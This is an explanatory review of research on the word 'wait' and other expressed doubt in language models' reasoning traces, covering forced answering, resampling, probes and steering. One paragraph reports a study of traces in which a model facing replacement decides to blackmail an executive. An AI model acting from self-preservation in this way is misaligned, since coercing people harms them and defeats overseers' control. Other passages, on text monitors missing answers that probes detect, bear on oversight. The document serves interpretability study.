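The word "wait" was not uniquely effective in these experiments. In *s1*, "Hmm" did as well except on one AIME problem, and a word's ordinary meaning may have little effect on a model. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that "Okay" can cue a base model to reason. After the researchers replaced "Okay" with "Chicken" in the training data, accuracy with "Chicken" as the cue rose from 2.0% to 37.5%, close to the result for "Okay". The cue's effect depended on the kind of text that had followed the word in training.

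A cue's effect also depends on its position. Adding one at the second paragraph made the model's internal states more like those in reasoning traces, but adding it at the fourth had no clear effect. "Wait" at the end of a long trace may therefore do much less than a cue near the start.

Extra text alone is also a poor explanation. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained by reinforcement learning with a strict limit on response length. One was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. When later allowed 64,000, it still averaged only about 5,000 on AIME problems and scored some 30 points below the original model, which averaged about 27,000. Longer reasoning could clearly solve many of the problems it was getting wrong.

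Zavidnyi and colleagues then removed the trained model's final answer, appended "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times. The model wrote roughly 2,600 to 2,700 more tokens. Its accuracy did not change on the AIME, but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 5.0 points on a programming benchmark. They conclude that the training had both compressed the model's reasoning and taught it to stop early. The added text was only about a tenth of what the original model wrote, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from much longer continuations, though it does show that appending "Wait" is not a reliable way to produce them.

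The remaining explanation, that "wait" invites a model to change its answer, best fits the mixed results. Adding it should help most when a model has stopped too soon or is probably wrong, and do harm when the answer is already right. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) found a pattern like this in 9-billion-parameter models. A model trained repeatedly on the same solutions lost much more accuracy after further fine-tuning than one trained on them once. Appending "Wait" to responses that were very short or had no properly marked answer removed 41% of the repeatedly trained model's extra accuracy loss after one kind of fine-tuning, but only 6.5% after another. In models without such damage, the same procedure lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 points, and in one case by 9.3.

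Adding "wait" therefore seems to work mainly by making the model reconsider a question when it was about to stop, and other words can do the same. The software adds "wait" to right and wrong answers alike, so the word doesn't indicate whether an answer is wrong.

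## Which re-checking steps affect the final answer

Some of the doubts a model writes unprompted may affect its final answer far more than others. To find out which ones do, researchers take a finished reasoning trace and alter it at a single step. They can cut the trace off there and have the model answer immediately, change the step's content, or delete everything from that step on and have the model rewrite it. The same "Wait" can seem to have no effect on the answer under one method and a decisive effect under another.

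### Cutting the trace short

Forced answering cuts off the model's reasoning trace and makes it answer immediately. Doing this after every sentence shows which answer the model would have given at each point. Kang and colleagues looked for the first answer a model wrote down, but forced answering can reveal an answer before the model has written any.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* uses this to measure each step. The step confidence $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to its eventual answer (in practice, to that answer's first token) when the software cuts the trace after sentence $i$. The commitment boundary $i^*$ is the sentence with the largest rise:

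$$\Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i \Delta_i$$

Here is how that might look for the pencil trace, with invented figures.

| Trace cut after | Probability of 408 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| (no trace) | 0.10 | |
| I need 17 × 24. | 0.12 | +0.02 |
| 17 × 20 = 340, and 17 × 4 = 58. | 0.05 | −0.07 |
| Adding them gives 398. | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Wait, let me check 17 × 4. | 0.06 | +0.05 |
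| 10 × 4 = 40 and 7 × 4 = 28, which makes 68. | 0.93 | +0.87 |
| So the total is 340 + 68 = 408. | 0.99 | +0.06 |

The boundary is the sentence that recalculates 17 × 4, and the "Wait" before it gets almost no credit. The table uses the definition of step confidence in the paper's appendix. The main text instead defines it as the probability of the model's most likely token. Under that definition, the largest jump could come at "Adding them gives 398", where the model comes to assign high probability to a wrong answer.

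The researchers tested three models on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. The boundary came early in Google's Gemma-4-26B, often after 13% to 23% of the tokens, and much later in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, after 43% to 68%. In Qwen3-14B's MATH-500 traces, it typically came by about the midpoint, since a probe that hardly ever fired before the boundary fired with a median of 48% of the tokens remaining. The change was also abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest.

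Before the boundary, models often gave a wrong answer with some confidence and later dropped it. When gpt-oss-20b did this on MATH-500, its traces were more than twice as long as when it went straight to its final answer. Separate traces of the same problem mostly contained the same wrong answers (median overlap 0.71, where 1 means identical sets). This looks more like working on the problem than pretending to reconsider out of habit.

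The words "wait" and "but" remain about as common after the boundary as before it, which does not show that the later re-checks were performative. A re-check that overturns the answer produces a jump of its own, as in the pencil trace, so it will usually be the boundary or come before it. It is therefore close to true by definition that re-checks after the boundary leave the answer unchanged. The informative result is how early the boundary falls. A check that changes nothing may still have been worth making, as with the proofreader.

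A second test is less circular. The researchers altered a share of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on the 2025 AIME by up to 5 in either direction. They either altered numbers before the boundary and removed the text after it, or altered numbers after the boundary and kept the text before it. They then forced an answer.

| Numbers altered | Answer survived, altered before the boundary (%) | Answer survived, altered after it (%) |
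|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61 | 95 |
| 50% | 27 | 72 |

The earlier text clearly affects the answer more, but the later text also matters. Altering half the numbers in the later text changed the answer in 28% of runs, even though all the reasoning that had produced the answer was still there. In some of those runs, the model may have copied an altered restatement of its answer. The comparison is also uneven, because the model could fall back on intact reasoning only when the later text was changed. Keeping an intact re-check after a corrupted calculation would have shown whether the re-check could recover the answer.

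The choice of traces affects these results too. The researchers dropped every trace where the model was right without reasoning, and every trace where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. Confidence therefore rose by at least 0.5 over each remaining trace, though not necessarily in a single sentence. Leaving out the easy problems probably makes the boundary look later than it would be in ordinary use, because on those problems the model has its answer before it starts reasoning.

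The measured effect of a cut also depends on what the cut is compared with. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports an effect for steps that a detector had flagged as empty of 0.078 compared with a cut at a random place, but only 0.028 compared with a cut two steps away. Both figures are pooled over 56 combinations of model and benchmark.

### Altering a step

The True-Thinking Score does test whether an intact step can rescue corrupted reasoning. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, treat each sentence as a step $s$ and make an altered copy $s'$ by shifting its numbers by up to 3. They do the same to all the earlier sentences $C$, giving $C'$. In each case they cut the trace after the step, force an answer, and record the probability of the answer $y^*$ that the model gives after the full trace. The score averages two effects:

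$$N(s) = P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')$$

$$S(s) = P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')$$

$$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|N(s)| + |S(s)|\big)$$

$N$ measures whether the step is necessary when everything before it is sound, and $S$ measures whether it is sufficient to return the model to its answer when everything before it is corrupt.

Suppose the pencil model had made no slip. It wrote 68 and 408, then checked that 10 × 4 = 40 and 7 × 4 = 28, which makes 68. The probabilities of 408 might be:

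| | Check intact | Check altered |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The necessity effect is only 0.02 because the earlier steps already gave the answer. The sufficiency effect is 0.30, so the score, which averages the two, is 0.16. Testing necessity alone would have made this check look unimportant, although the model would have relied on it if the earlier arithmetic had been wrong. The score measures the size of an effect but not its direction, so a step that misleads the model can score as highly as one that helps.

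Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. In a revised version of their paper covering newer models, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps on the MATH dataset were decorative. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were calculations, but some were re-checks. In one re-check, a model had already calculated the side of an octagon as $10\sqrt{2} - 10$, or about 4.14 inches. It then wrote "Wait", computed the same expression to more decimal places, and got 4.14 again. Every sentence of that re-check scored below 0.005.

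However, a score near zero can have several causes. The model may not be using that step. It may also be able to answer from the question alone, since many MATH problems are easy for these models, and in that case altering any part of the trace changes little. Or other steps may repeat the same information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that interfering with single steps revealed little about their roles, and attributes this to the model's ability to recover the answer from other steps.

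To test whether decorative steps could be removed, Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps in Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and had the model answer from the rest. This largely preserved accuracy, whereas deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. But the model may still have needed the deleted steps while it was writing the trace. For example, deleting "Wait, let me check 17 × 4" from the finished pencil trace wouldn't affect the answer as long as the recalculation stayed in, even if the model would never have recalculated without that sentence.

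The paper's training experiment partly answers that objection. After fine-tuning on 300 shortened traces, Nemotron3-Nano-30B wrote shorter traces unaided. Its accuracy stayed at 88% on MATH and rose from 76% to 87% on GSM8K. The average length on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488, a reduction of a third, though the paper reports 66%.

Sometimes a model writes a correct check but fails to use it. Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which earlier steps were corrupt, a later check was right, and the model still gave the wrong answer. They then added a steering vector to the tokens of the check. This vector was the average difference in activations between high-scoring and decorative steps. With the vector added at the most effective layer, the model gave the right answer in about 51% of these cases.

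### What altered numbers can show about doubt

Sentences such as "Wait, is that right?" contain no numbers to alter, so Zhao and colleagues delete them and compare the model's forced answers with and without them. But the model has to answer immediately, before it can do any checking the sentence might have prompted. A sentence that works only by starting a re-check will therefore score close to zero, however valuable the re-check would have been. Low scores are meaningful for the arithmetic in a re-check, but they are very weak evidence about whether the "Wait" that introduces it matters.

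Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, avoid the problem by letting the model continue from an altered step. They took questions that the model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning and deleted everything after that step. The model could then follow the error, correct it openly (as in "wait, the problem says 3, not 7"), or return to the right reasoning without comment. The table gives percentages for Gemma-2-9B-IT, an ordinary model from Google, on GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions.

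| Test | Usual accuracy | Recovered without comment | Corrected openly | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

On GSM8K, the model almost always recovered from the error, and it hardly ever expressed doubt when it did. The split between silent and open recovery is unreliable because it depends heavily on the instructions given to the language model that classified the responses. Across four versions of those instructions, the share of recoveries classed as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. But when two people labelled 500 cases, most of their disagreements with the paper were over corrections it had classed as open and they classed as silent, so the true rate of open correction is probably lower than the table shows.

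The last column is much better supported, and it depends on how hard the task is. Altered numbers misled the model in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard. Re-checking can therefore help most on problems where the model relies on its written steps. Jia and Mu also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which followed errors less often. They attribute this to reinforcement learning, although this model learned by imitating R1's traces.

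Tests that plant an error in a trace and look only for a changed answer can penalize successful checking. If the model notices the error and corrects it, its answer stays the same, and the altered step is scored as unimportant. *CRoS* (2026) reports that a model rewarded during training when planted errors changed its answer corrected itself less, and 31% of its steps explored the problem, compared with 80% under an outcome reward. When rewards were instead based on cutting text out, models wrote less informative traces, which often never derived the answer explicitly.

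### Writing the rest again

Resampling captures the effect a sentence has through the text the model writes after it. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) had the model finish each trace 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. They scored the sentence with the divergence measure described earlier, which compares the final answers with and without it.

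The study used a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces and ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, it examined one trace that reached the right answer and one that reached a wrong answer. The traces averaged 144 sentences, which GPT-4o sorted into eight types. Sentences that made a plan and sentences that expressed uncertainty or backtracked had the greatest effect on the final answer. Sentences that recalled facts or did calculations had less effect. Sentences that verified earlier work, which mostly came in the second half of a trace, also had little effect. In an 8-billion-parameter model, planning and uncertainty again had more effect than facts and calculations.

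This is some of the best evidence that expressed doubt can change the direction of a reasoning trace, but it comes from only 20 traces per model, on problems chosen because their outcome was uncertain. The uncertainty category is also broad, ranging from "Hmm, let's see" to outright changes of approach.

The same method can measure whether one sentence makes another more likely. In one trace, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It got 89 and wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." That sentence caused re-checking: it raised the probability of each of five later sentences, in which the model checked its work or expressed doubt again, by 25 to 32 percentage points. But the model had counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, missed the error in every check, and answered 89 instead of 90.

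*Thought Branches* also measures how persistent a sentence's content is by counting the rounds of resampling it takes before that content stops reappearing. The researchers tested this on traces in which a model facing replacement decides to blackmail an executive. Ordinary resampling gave every type of sentence a similar score. When the researchers compared only traces in which the content did not reappear, sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect, while dramatic statements about the model's own survival had almost none. Sentences that sound like the reason for a decision may contribute little to it, and the same could be true of sentences that sound like doubt.

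The paper also compared sentences the model might have written at a given point with sentences that people wrote and inserted. Some expressed doubt, while others introduced a question, a pause or an alternative. In the blackmail traces, the model's own sentences affected the decision much more than the handwritten ones, which had little effect. In mathematics the contrast was weaker, and handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan slightly more often than the model's own (64.7% against 55.1%). Experiments that insert "Wait, is that correct?" into a solution, as Kim and colleagues did, may therefore be more trustworthy in mathematics than elsewhere.

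A missing re-check can also affect the final answer. "Wait" appeared 30% less often when multiple-choice questions included a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that pointed to a wrong answer. The hint's influence usually built up gradually over the trace. Hints may work partly by making the model less likely to go back over its reasoning.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) applied resampling to longer traces, with 50 continuations from each step. They counted a step as consequential if it very probably changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Such steps were fairly rare, and rarer on easy problems. When Qwen3-1.7B reasoned at length and got the right answer, its consequential steps were most often calculations or expressions of uncertainty. Calculations ranked higher here than in *Thought Anchors*, perhaps because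 a model this small often makes mistakes in them, so getting one right affects the final answer.

One geometry trace contains two re-checks that look almost alike. In the first, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and checked again, which did not change its chance of reaching the right answer. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A" and found a wrong sign, which raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. The second doubt named a specific place to look, but resampling was needed to show that it was the right place.

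### Why the methods disagree

Forced answering measures whether the answer was already available at a given point, while resampling measures whether the trace would have continued differently. The pencil trace illustrates the difference, using the figures from the table above and the earlier assumption that 95% of continuations reach 408 with the "Wait" sentence and 50% without it. The 97% figure is also invented.

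| Sentence | Probability of 408 if forced to answer | Continuations that reach 408 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, let me check 17 × 4. | 1% → 6% | 50% → 95% |
| 10 × 4 = 40 and 7 × 4 = 28, which makes 68. | 6% → 93% | 95% → 97% |

Forced answering and resampling point to different steps, and both results are valid. With forced answering, the arithmetic matters because the model can answer 408 only after it has written 68, while with resampling the "Wait" matters because the arithmetic was nearly certain to follow it.

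Bogdan and colleagues saw this reversal in real traces. When they used forced answering on the same sentences, calculations ranked as the most important type. In one trace, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero. It then wrote "Wait, is that always the case?" and a second doubt that mentioned leading zeros, but its chance of reaching the correct answer kept falling. The chance rose sharply only with the next sentence, which proposed converting the number to decimal and led to the correct answer, 19. Forced answering missed this turning point because the model had not yet calculated anything that would have let it answer 19.

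The example also shows why doubt and planning are hard to separate. The sentence that changed the outcome began with "Alternatively, maybe" and followed directly from the doubt before it. The researchers list five replacements for this sentence. In the two that led to the right answer, the model starts converting the number. The three that failed include "Let me think about the conversion process", in which the model keeps hesitating and doesn't choose a method.

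Continuing a response from a given step and forcing an immediate answer there measure different things, and confusing the two can lead to wrong conclusions. Du and colleagues found that when Qwen3-1.7B reasoned at length, 61% of its responses were already more likely than not to end correctly from the first step, compared with 24% when it answered without long reasoning. They conclude that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But each continuation in their test included a full trace of new reasoning. The result therefore shows that the model reliably solves those problems when it reasons, which may be because it nearly always re-checks its work. Showing that it didn't need to reason would require forcing it to answer at the first step.

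Resampling also has the limitation described earlier. It gives a low score to a "Wait" that led to a correction if the model would have made the same check without it.

The methods agree more about doubt that comes late. Bogdan and colleagues excluded every sentence after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, so their high scores for backtracking apply only to doubts that arose before the answer was largely settled. The many "waits" after the commitment boundary are mostly outside the part of the trace they scored.

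## Whether expressed doubt matches doubt inside the model

Altering or resampling a trace shows how a sentence affects the answer, but not whether the model was unsure when it wrote the sentence. Testing that requires a measure of the model's uncertainty that doesn't rely on the doubt it expresses. In the pencil trace, researchers would need to check whether the model's internal activity just after 398 already differed from what it would have been if the model had multiplied correctly.

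### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe reads information such as the likely answer from a model's activations, the several thousand numbers that each layer produces for each token. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes the probability of each answer $k$ from the activations $h$ at a single token:

$$p(k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot h + b_j)}$$

Researchers train the probe's weights $w_k$ and $b_k$ on example traces without changing the model, then test the probe on questions not used in training.

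If the probe's predictions are accurate, the activations contain information about the answer. Researchers often call this the model's "belief", but that overstates the evidence. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, although the child doesn't use those bones to know how old they are. Similarly, a model may contain information that doesn't affect what it writes. A powerful probe may also compute part of the answer itself.

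*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a linear probe of models' internal activations told faulty reasoning from sound reasoning with a score of 0.95. In random pairs of one faulty and one sound example, the probe rated the faulty one as more suspect 95% of the time, where guessing would score 0.5. The confidence the models stated in words was uninformative about whether their reasoning was faulty. The probe already scored 0.79 at the first reasoning step, before any error had appeared in the text, though some of that early signal may reflect the difficulty of the problem.

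The researchers then tried four ways of using the signal to correct the errors, and all four failed. In one, they copied activations from correct traces into wrong ones, which made the output incoherent and reduced accuracy to zero. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because an intervention that makes the output incoherent can't show whether the model normally uses the signal. Stated confidence also isn't always so inaccurate. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that modern reasoning models state their confidence fairly accurately.

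### Reading the answer before the model writes it

Boppana and colleagues studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, using probes to compare what the models wrote with the information in their activations. The models answered four-option questions from a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, which requires more reasoning.

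The researchers used a probe, forced answering and a text monitor to predict each model's eventual answer, right or wrong, from successive points in its trace. The monitor, another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash), read the trace so far and either named the option the model was leaning towards or abstained.

An ordinary linear probe barely beat guessing, with an accuracy of 31.9% on R1's MMLU traces. The answer is evidently not present at every token. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which learns which tokens to look at. In simplified form, it replaces $h$ with a weighted average of the activations at all the tokens so far:

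$$\bar{h} = \sum_i a_i h_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot h_j)}$$

The vector $q$ is also learned, and it gives more weight to tokens that help the prediction. This probe averaged 88.0% over all positions in the trace.

As a check, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and it scored 28.2%. They take this as evidence that the real probe reads out information the model has already computed. But no probe can learn a general rule from random labels, however much computing it does, so the check can't show whether the real probe reads out that information or computes it itself. Forced answering supports their claim better because the model itself produces the answer.

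On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, R1's answers became predictable gradually, and the monitor's accuracy rose at about the same rate. Boppana and colleagues summarise this as a performativity rate, which is how fast the monitor's accuracy rises over the trace minus how fast the probe's does. If the monitor's accuracy rose steadily from 40% to 95% and the probe's from 85% to 100%, the rate would be 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40.

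| Model and test | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answering compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate differs sharply between easy and hard questions for R1 but much less for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA-Diamond is still about half its rate on MMLU. The rate also doesn't capture a constant gap between the probe and the monitor. If the probe stayed 30 points ahead throughout, the two would rise equally fast and the rate would be zero, even though the text would be leaving out information that the probe detects.

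Some of the gap arises because the researchers told the monitor not to solve the question itself and to decline to answer when in doubt. It can therefore rarely be right at the start of a trace, while the probe can be right there whenever the model has a good first guess. A large gap on MMLU shows that R1 could usually have answered at once and that its text did not reveal this. The reasoning may still have been useful, since the model may have been checking its first guess.

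One of R1's traces, on a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", fits the word "performative" well. The probe gave one option a probability of more than 90% before the trace began, and its prediction stayed steady throughout. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times.

In another trace, about what a line of Python 3 code would print, the probe's confidence rose to 90% for an option that was right only for Python 2. At the 38th step, R1's reasoning text identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. So a probe can show high confidence in an answer that the model later abandons.

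The researchers also tried stopping R1's reasoning early. When they stopped it as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence on MMLU and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold kept the same share of accuracy with half the tokens. Much of the later text was therefore unnecessary for choosing an option, but stopping early still lowered accuracy.

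When forced to answer early, models often gave their eventual answer before any reasoning in the text pointed to it. This is further evidence against Kim and colleagues' claim that unwritten information is inert.

### Doubt in traces where the probe is confident

After a model has settled on an answer, it may write a confident-looking summary or go on expressing doubt. To test which it does, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark three kinds of step, which they call inflection points. In a backtrack the model corrects earlier reasoning, in a realisation it changes direction because of a new insight, and in a reconsideration it questions what came before, often with "Hmm" or "But wait". They told Gemini to mark only real changes of course, so many routine expressions of doubt would not count.

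A trace counted as highly confident if the probe gave at least 90% to its top answer at the start and never dropped below that. On MMLU, 215 of 522 traces from R1 and 124 of 514 from GPT-OSS met this standard. The table gives the number of inflection points per step, where a step is a paragraph.

| Type of step | R1, highly confident | R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, highly confident | GPT-OSS, other traces |
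|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtrack | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| All three | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Inflection points were about twice as common when the probe was not confident throughout, and the difference appeared in both models. This is evidence that expressed doubt carries information about the model's internal state.

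The paper's abstract makes the much stronger claim that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. A twofold difference in rates is far too small to support that. R1's overall rate of 0.038 per step implies that traces outside the highly confident group contained about 85% of its inflection points, but also about 72% of its steps. Those traces also did not necessarily contain large shifts, since they would include any trace in which the probe stayed at 85% confidence from beginning to end.

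Another difficulty is that some of the twofold difference could come from how highly confident traces are defined. The attention probe reads the activations at every token so far, including the words of doubt. If R1 writes "But wait, maybe it's C", that sentence may lower the probe's confidence, and the trace then no longer qualifies as highly confident. Sorting the traces by the probe's confidence before the first word of reasoning would avoid the problem.

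A high reading also reflects confidence only in the choice between four options. A model can be sure of its choice but unsure about a date or calculation it used to get there, and expressing doubt about that step would be sincere even when the reading is high.

### Whether the doubt or the internal shift comes first

If expressed doubt reports a change inside the model, the change should come before the doubt is written. It should come afterwards if writing the doubt causes the model to recheck its work. The pencil trace fits the second case, because the model switches from 398 to 408 only when it recalculates. If a model detected the error while writing 398, the change might instead come first and cause it to write "Wait".

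Boppana and colleagues counted a shift whenever the probability of the top answer changed by 20% from one step to the next. They checked whether an inflection point followed within ten steps, and also whether shifts followed inflection points.

For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as elsewhere, but inflection points barely predicted later shifts. This pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the paper's main text reports that doubt instead tended to come before the shift on both tests.

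Results in the appendix partly contradict that account of GPT-OSS. On MMLU, 59% of the windows after a shift contained a reconsideration, compared with 35% of those without a shift. The rate was also higher after a shift in R1. In some settings, inflection points also predicted later shifts. Changing the window size or the shift threshold altered the results substantially, and the researchers conclude that there is no simple local relationship.

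A ten-step window is a coarse measure because more than a third of windows contain a reconsideration anyway. These results do not show whether the doubt follows the shift, causes it, or sometimes does one and sometimes the other. The link between doubt and confidence is clearer for whole traces than for individual sentences.

### Planting an error

The planted-error test by Kou and colleagues compares how often doubt markers follow correct steps and how often they follow the same steps with a calculation error inserted. It doesn't require access to activations.

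This gives two rates. The hit rate $H$ is how often a marker follows an error, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is how often one follows a correct step. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a model that wrote "Wait" after 70% of steps, regardless of whether they were correct, would still flag 70% of the errors.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates the ability to tell the two cases apart from the readiness to respond. It assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence for an error, and that the marker appears when this amount passes a threshold. The evidence varies according to a bell curve, and the curve for real errors lies further to the right. Sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to the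 midpoint between them:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. When $d'$ is zero, the marker doesn't distinguish errors from correct steps. A higher $c$ means the model writes the marker less readily. The model that writes "Wait" 70% of the time, whether or not the step is wrong, would have a $d'$ of zero and a $c$ of −0.52.

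The table applies the formulas to "wait" in OLMo-3, before and after a run of reinforcement learning called RL-Zero.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $z(H)$ | $z(F)$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL-Zero | 47.1% | 19.9% | −0.073 | −0.845 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After RL-Zero | 73.7% | 25.4% | 0.634 | −0.662 | 1.30 | 0.01 |

(The paper gives 1.29 for the last $d'$, after a small standard correction to the rates.) The trained model is better at telling errors from correct steps. It also writes "wait" more readily, as its threshold moved from well on the cautious side to almost exactly the midpoint. Most of the extra uses marked actual errors, since the hit rate rose by 26.6 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 5.5.

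Kou and colleagues also preregistered a broader measure that counted any marker on a list including "hmm", "actually" and "but". On that measure, $d'$ rose from 0.57 to 1.09 and $c$ fell from 0.11 to −0.24. The broader list separates errors from correct steps less well than "wait" alone, presumably because words such as "but" have many other uses. In two other OLMo-3 models, which learned from reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, $d'$ ended at 1.02 and 0.86. So the marker carries some information about errors in every case, but the amount varies by model.

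The researchers had predicted the opposite, that "wait" would become more frequent while losing its connection to errors. They also considered two other accounts. If "wait" is an "honest report", its sensitivity should rise as it becomes more frequent, and inserting it after a correct step should change little. If it is a "ritual", inserting or removing it should have no effect. The rise in $d'$ fits the "honest report" account.

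The insertion test was inconclusive. According to a judge model, the trained model revised a correct step in 20.8% of cases after an inserted "Wait" and 5.5% after an inserted "Next". If accurate, these rates would mean that "Wait" makes the model more likely to revise even correct steps. But the judge agreed poorly with human experts on a sample of these cases. An automatic measure of changed values found no difference, but it failed its own accuracy check.

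### Why noticing an error is not the same as being unsure

The planted-error test measures how a model responds to an error in the text, and a model can respond to an error while being certain that it is one. A teacher who sees 17 × 4 = 58 in a pupil's exercise book will probably be certain that it is wrong, and a model that writes "Wait" after the same line may be just as certain.

A model can be unsure about a step that happens to be correct. A "Wait" at that point would accurately reflect its uncertainty, but the test would count it as a false alarm. The test therefore can't show how much of the 25.4% false-alarm rate comes from habit and how much from sincere doubt about correct work.

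Planted errors are also probably easier to notice than a model's own. When a model writes 58 by itself, it has given that token a reasonable probability. An inserted error may stand out because the model would hardly ever have written it. The test also covers only arithmetic, so it provides little evidence about misread questions or wrong choices of method.

To measure how expressed doubt responds to uncertainty, researchers would need to estimate the model's uncertainty at each point in a trace, for example from how much its answers vary when resampled from there. They could then compare how often the model writes "Wait" when it is certain and when it is uncertain, using only points where the text so far is correct. Comparing highly confident traces with the rest comes closer to this than the planted-error test does, but that comparison is between whole traces and does not control for question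 difficulty.

### Changing the internal state

Both kinds of evidence so far are correlations between doubt words and something else. Steering can show causation because it changes the model's internal state while keeping the preceding text the same.

To build a steering vector, researchers collect activations at positions where a behaviour is about to occur and at positions for comparison. They subtract one average from the other to get a vector $v$, and add it to the activations as the model writes:

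$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{before backtracking}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{comparison}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ should make the behaviour more frequent, and a negative one less frequent.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, applied this to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and to the reasoning model DeepSeek made from it by training on R1's traces. GPT-4o marked where the reasoning model backtracked in 300 traces. The researchers ran both models over the same text and built one vector from each. The best vectors came from the tenth of 32 layers and from tokens 8 to 13 places before the backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence. Something in the model's state therefore seems to lead toward backtracking before the model writes "Wait".

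Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" far more often. Adding either model's vector to the base model had no such effect. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction. The base model thus already represented whatever the vector stands for, and the reasoning model had learned to respond to it by backtracking.

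The vector from the base model must act through later layers, because multiplying it by the matrix that converts activations into token scores does not noticeably raise the scores of "wait" or "but". This is what one would expect if the vector represented a reason to backtrack rather than the word "wait".

The researchers also tried other changes, such as adding the model's average activations or a vector built from deductive steps, but these had much weaker effects. Random noise also made the model write "Wait" somewhat more often, in text that remained coherent. The researchers don't explain why. Perhaps disturbing the model's state in almost any way makes it more likely to recheck its work. If so, the reaction would resemble a response to confusion, but nobody has shown that.

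### One direction does not account for all backtracking

Ward and colleagues then used their vector as a probe by measuring how strongly the model's activations pointed in its direction during ordinary writing. It predicted backtracking poorly. The direction was present in much of the text, including places where no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was absent. The vector also needed a moderate strength to have any effect. The researchers suggest that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

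The earlier experiments by Troitskii and colleagues point to the same conclusion. Different internal features before "wait" led to different behaviour, including starting again, recalling a fact, expressing uncertainty and double-checking. The same word can therefore follow from several internal states, only some of which resemble doubt.

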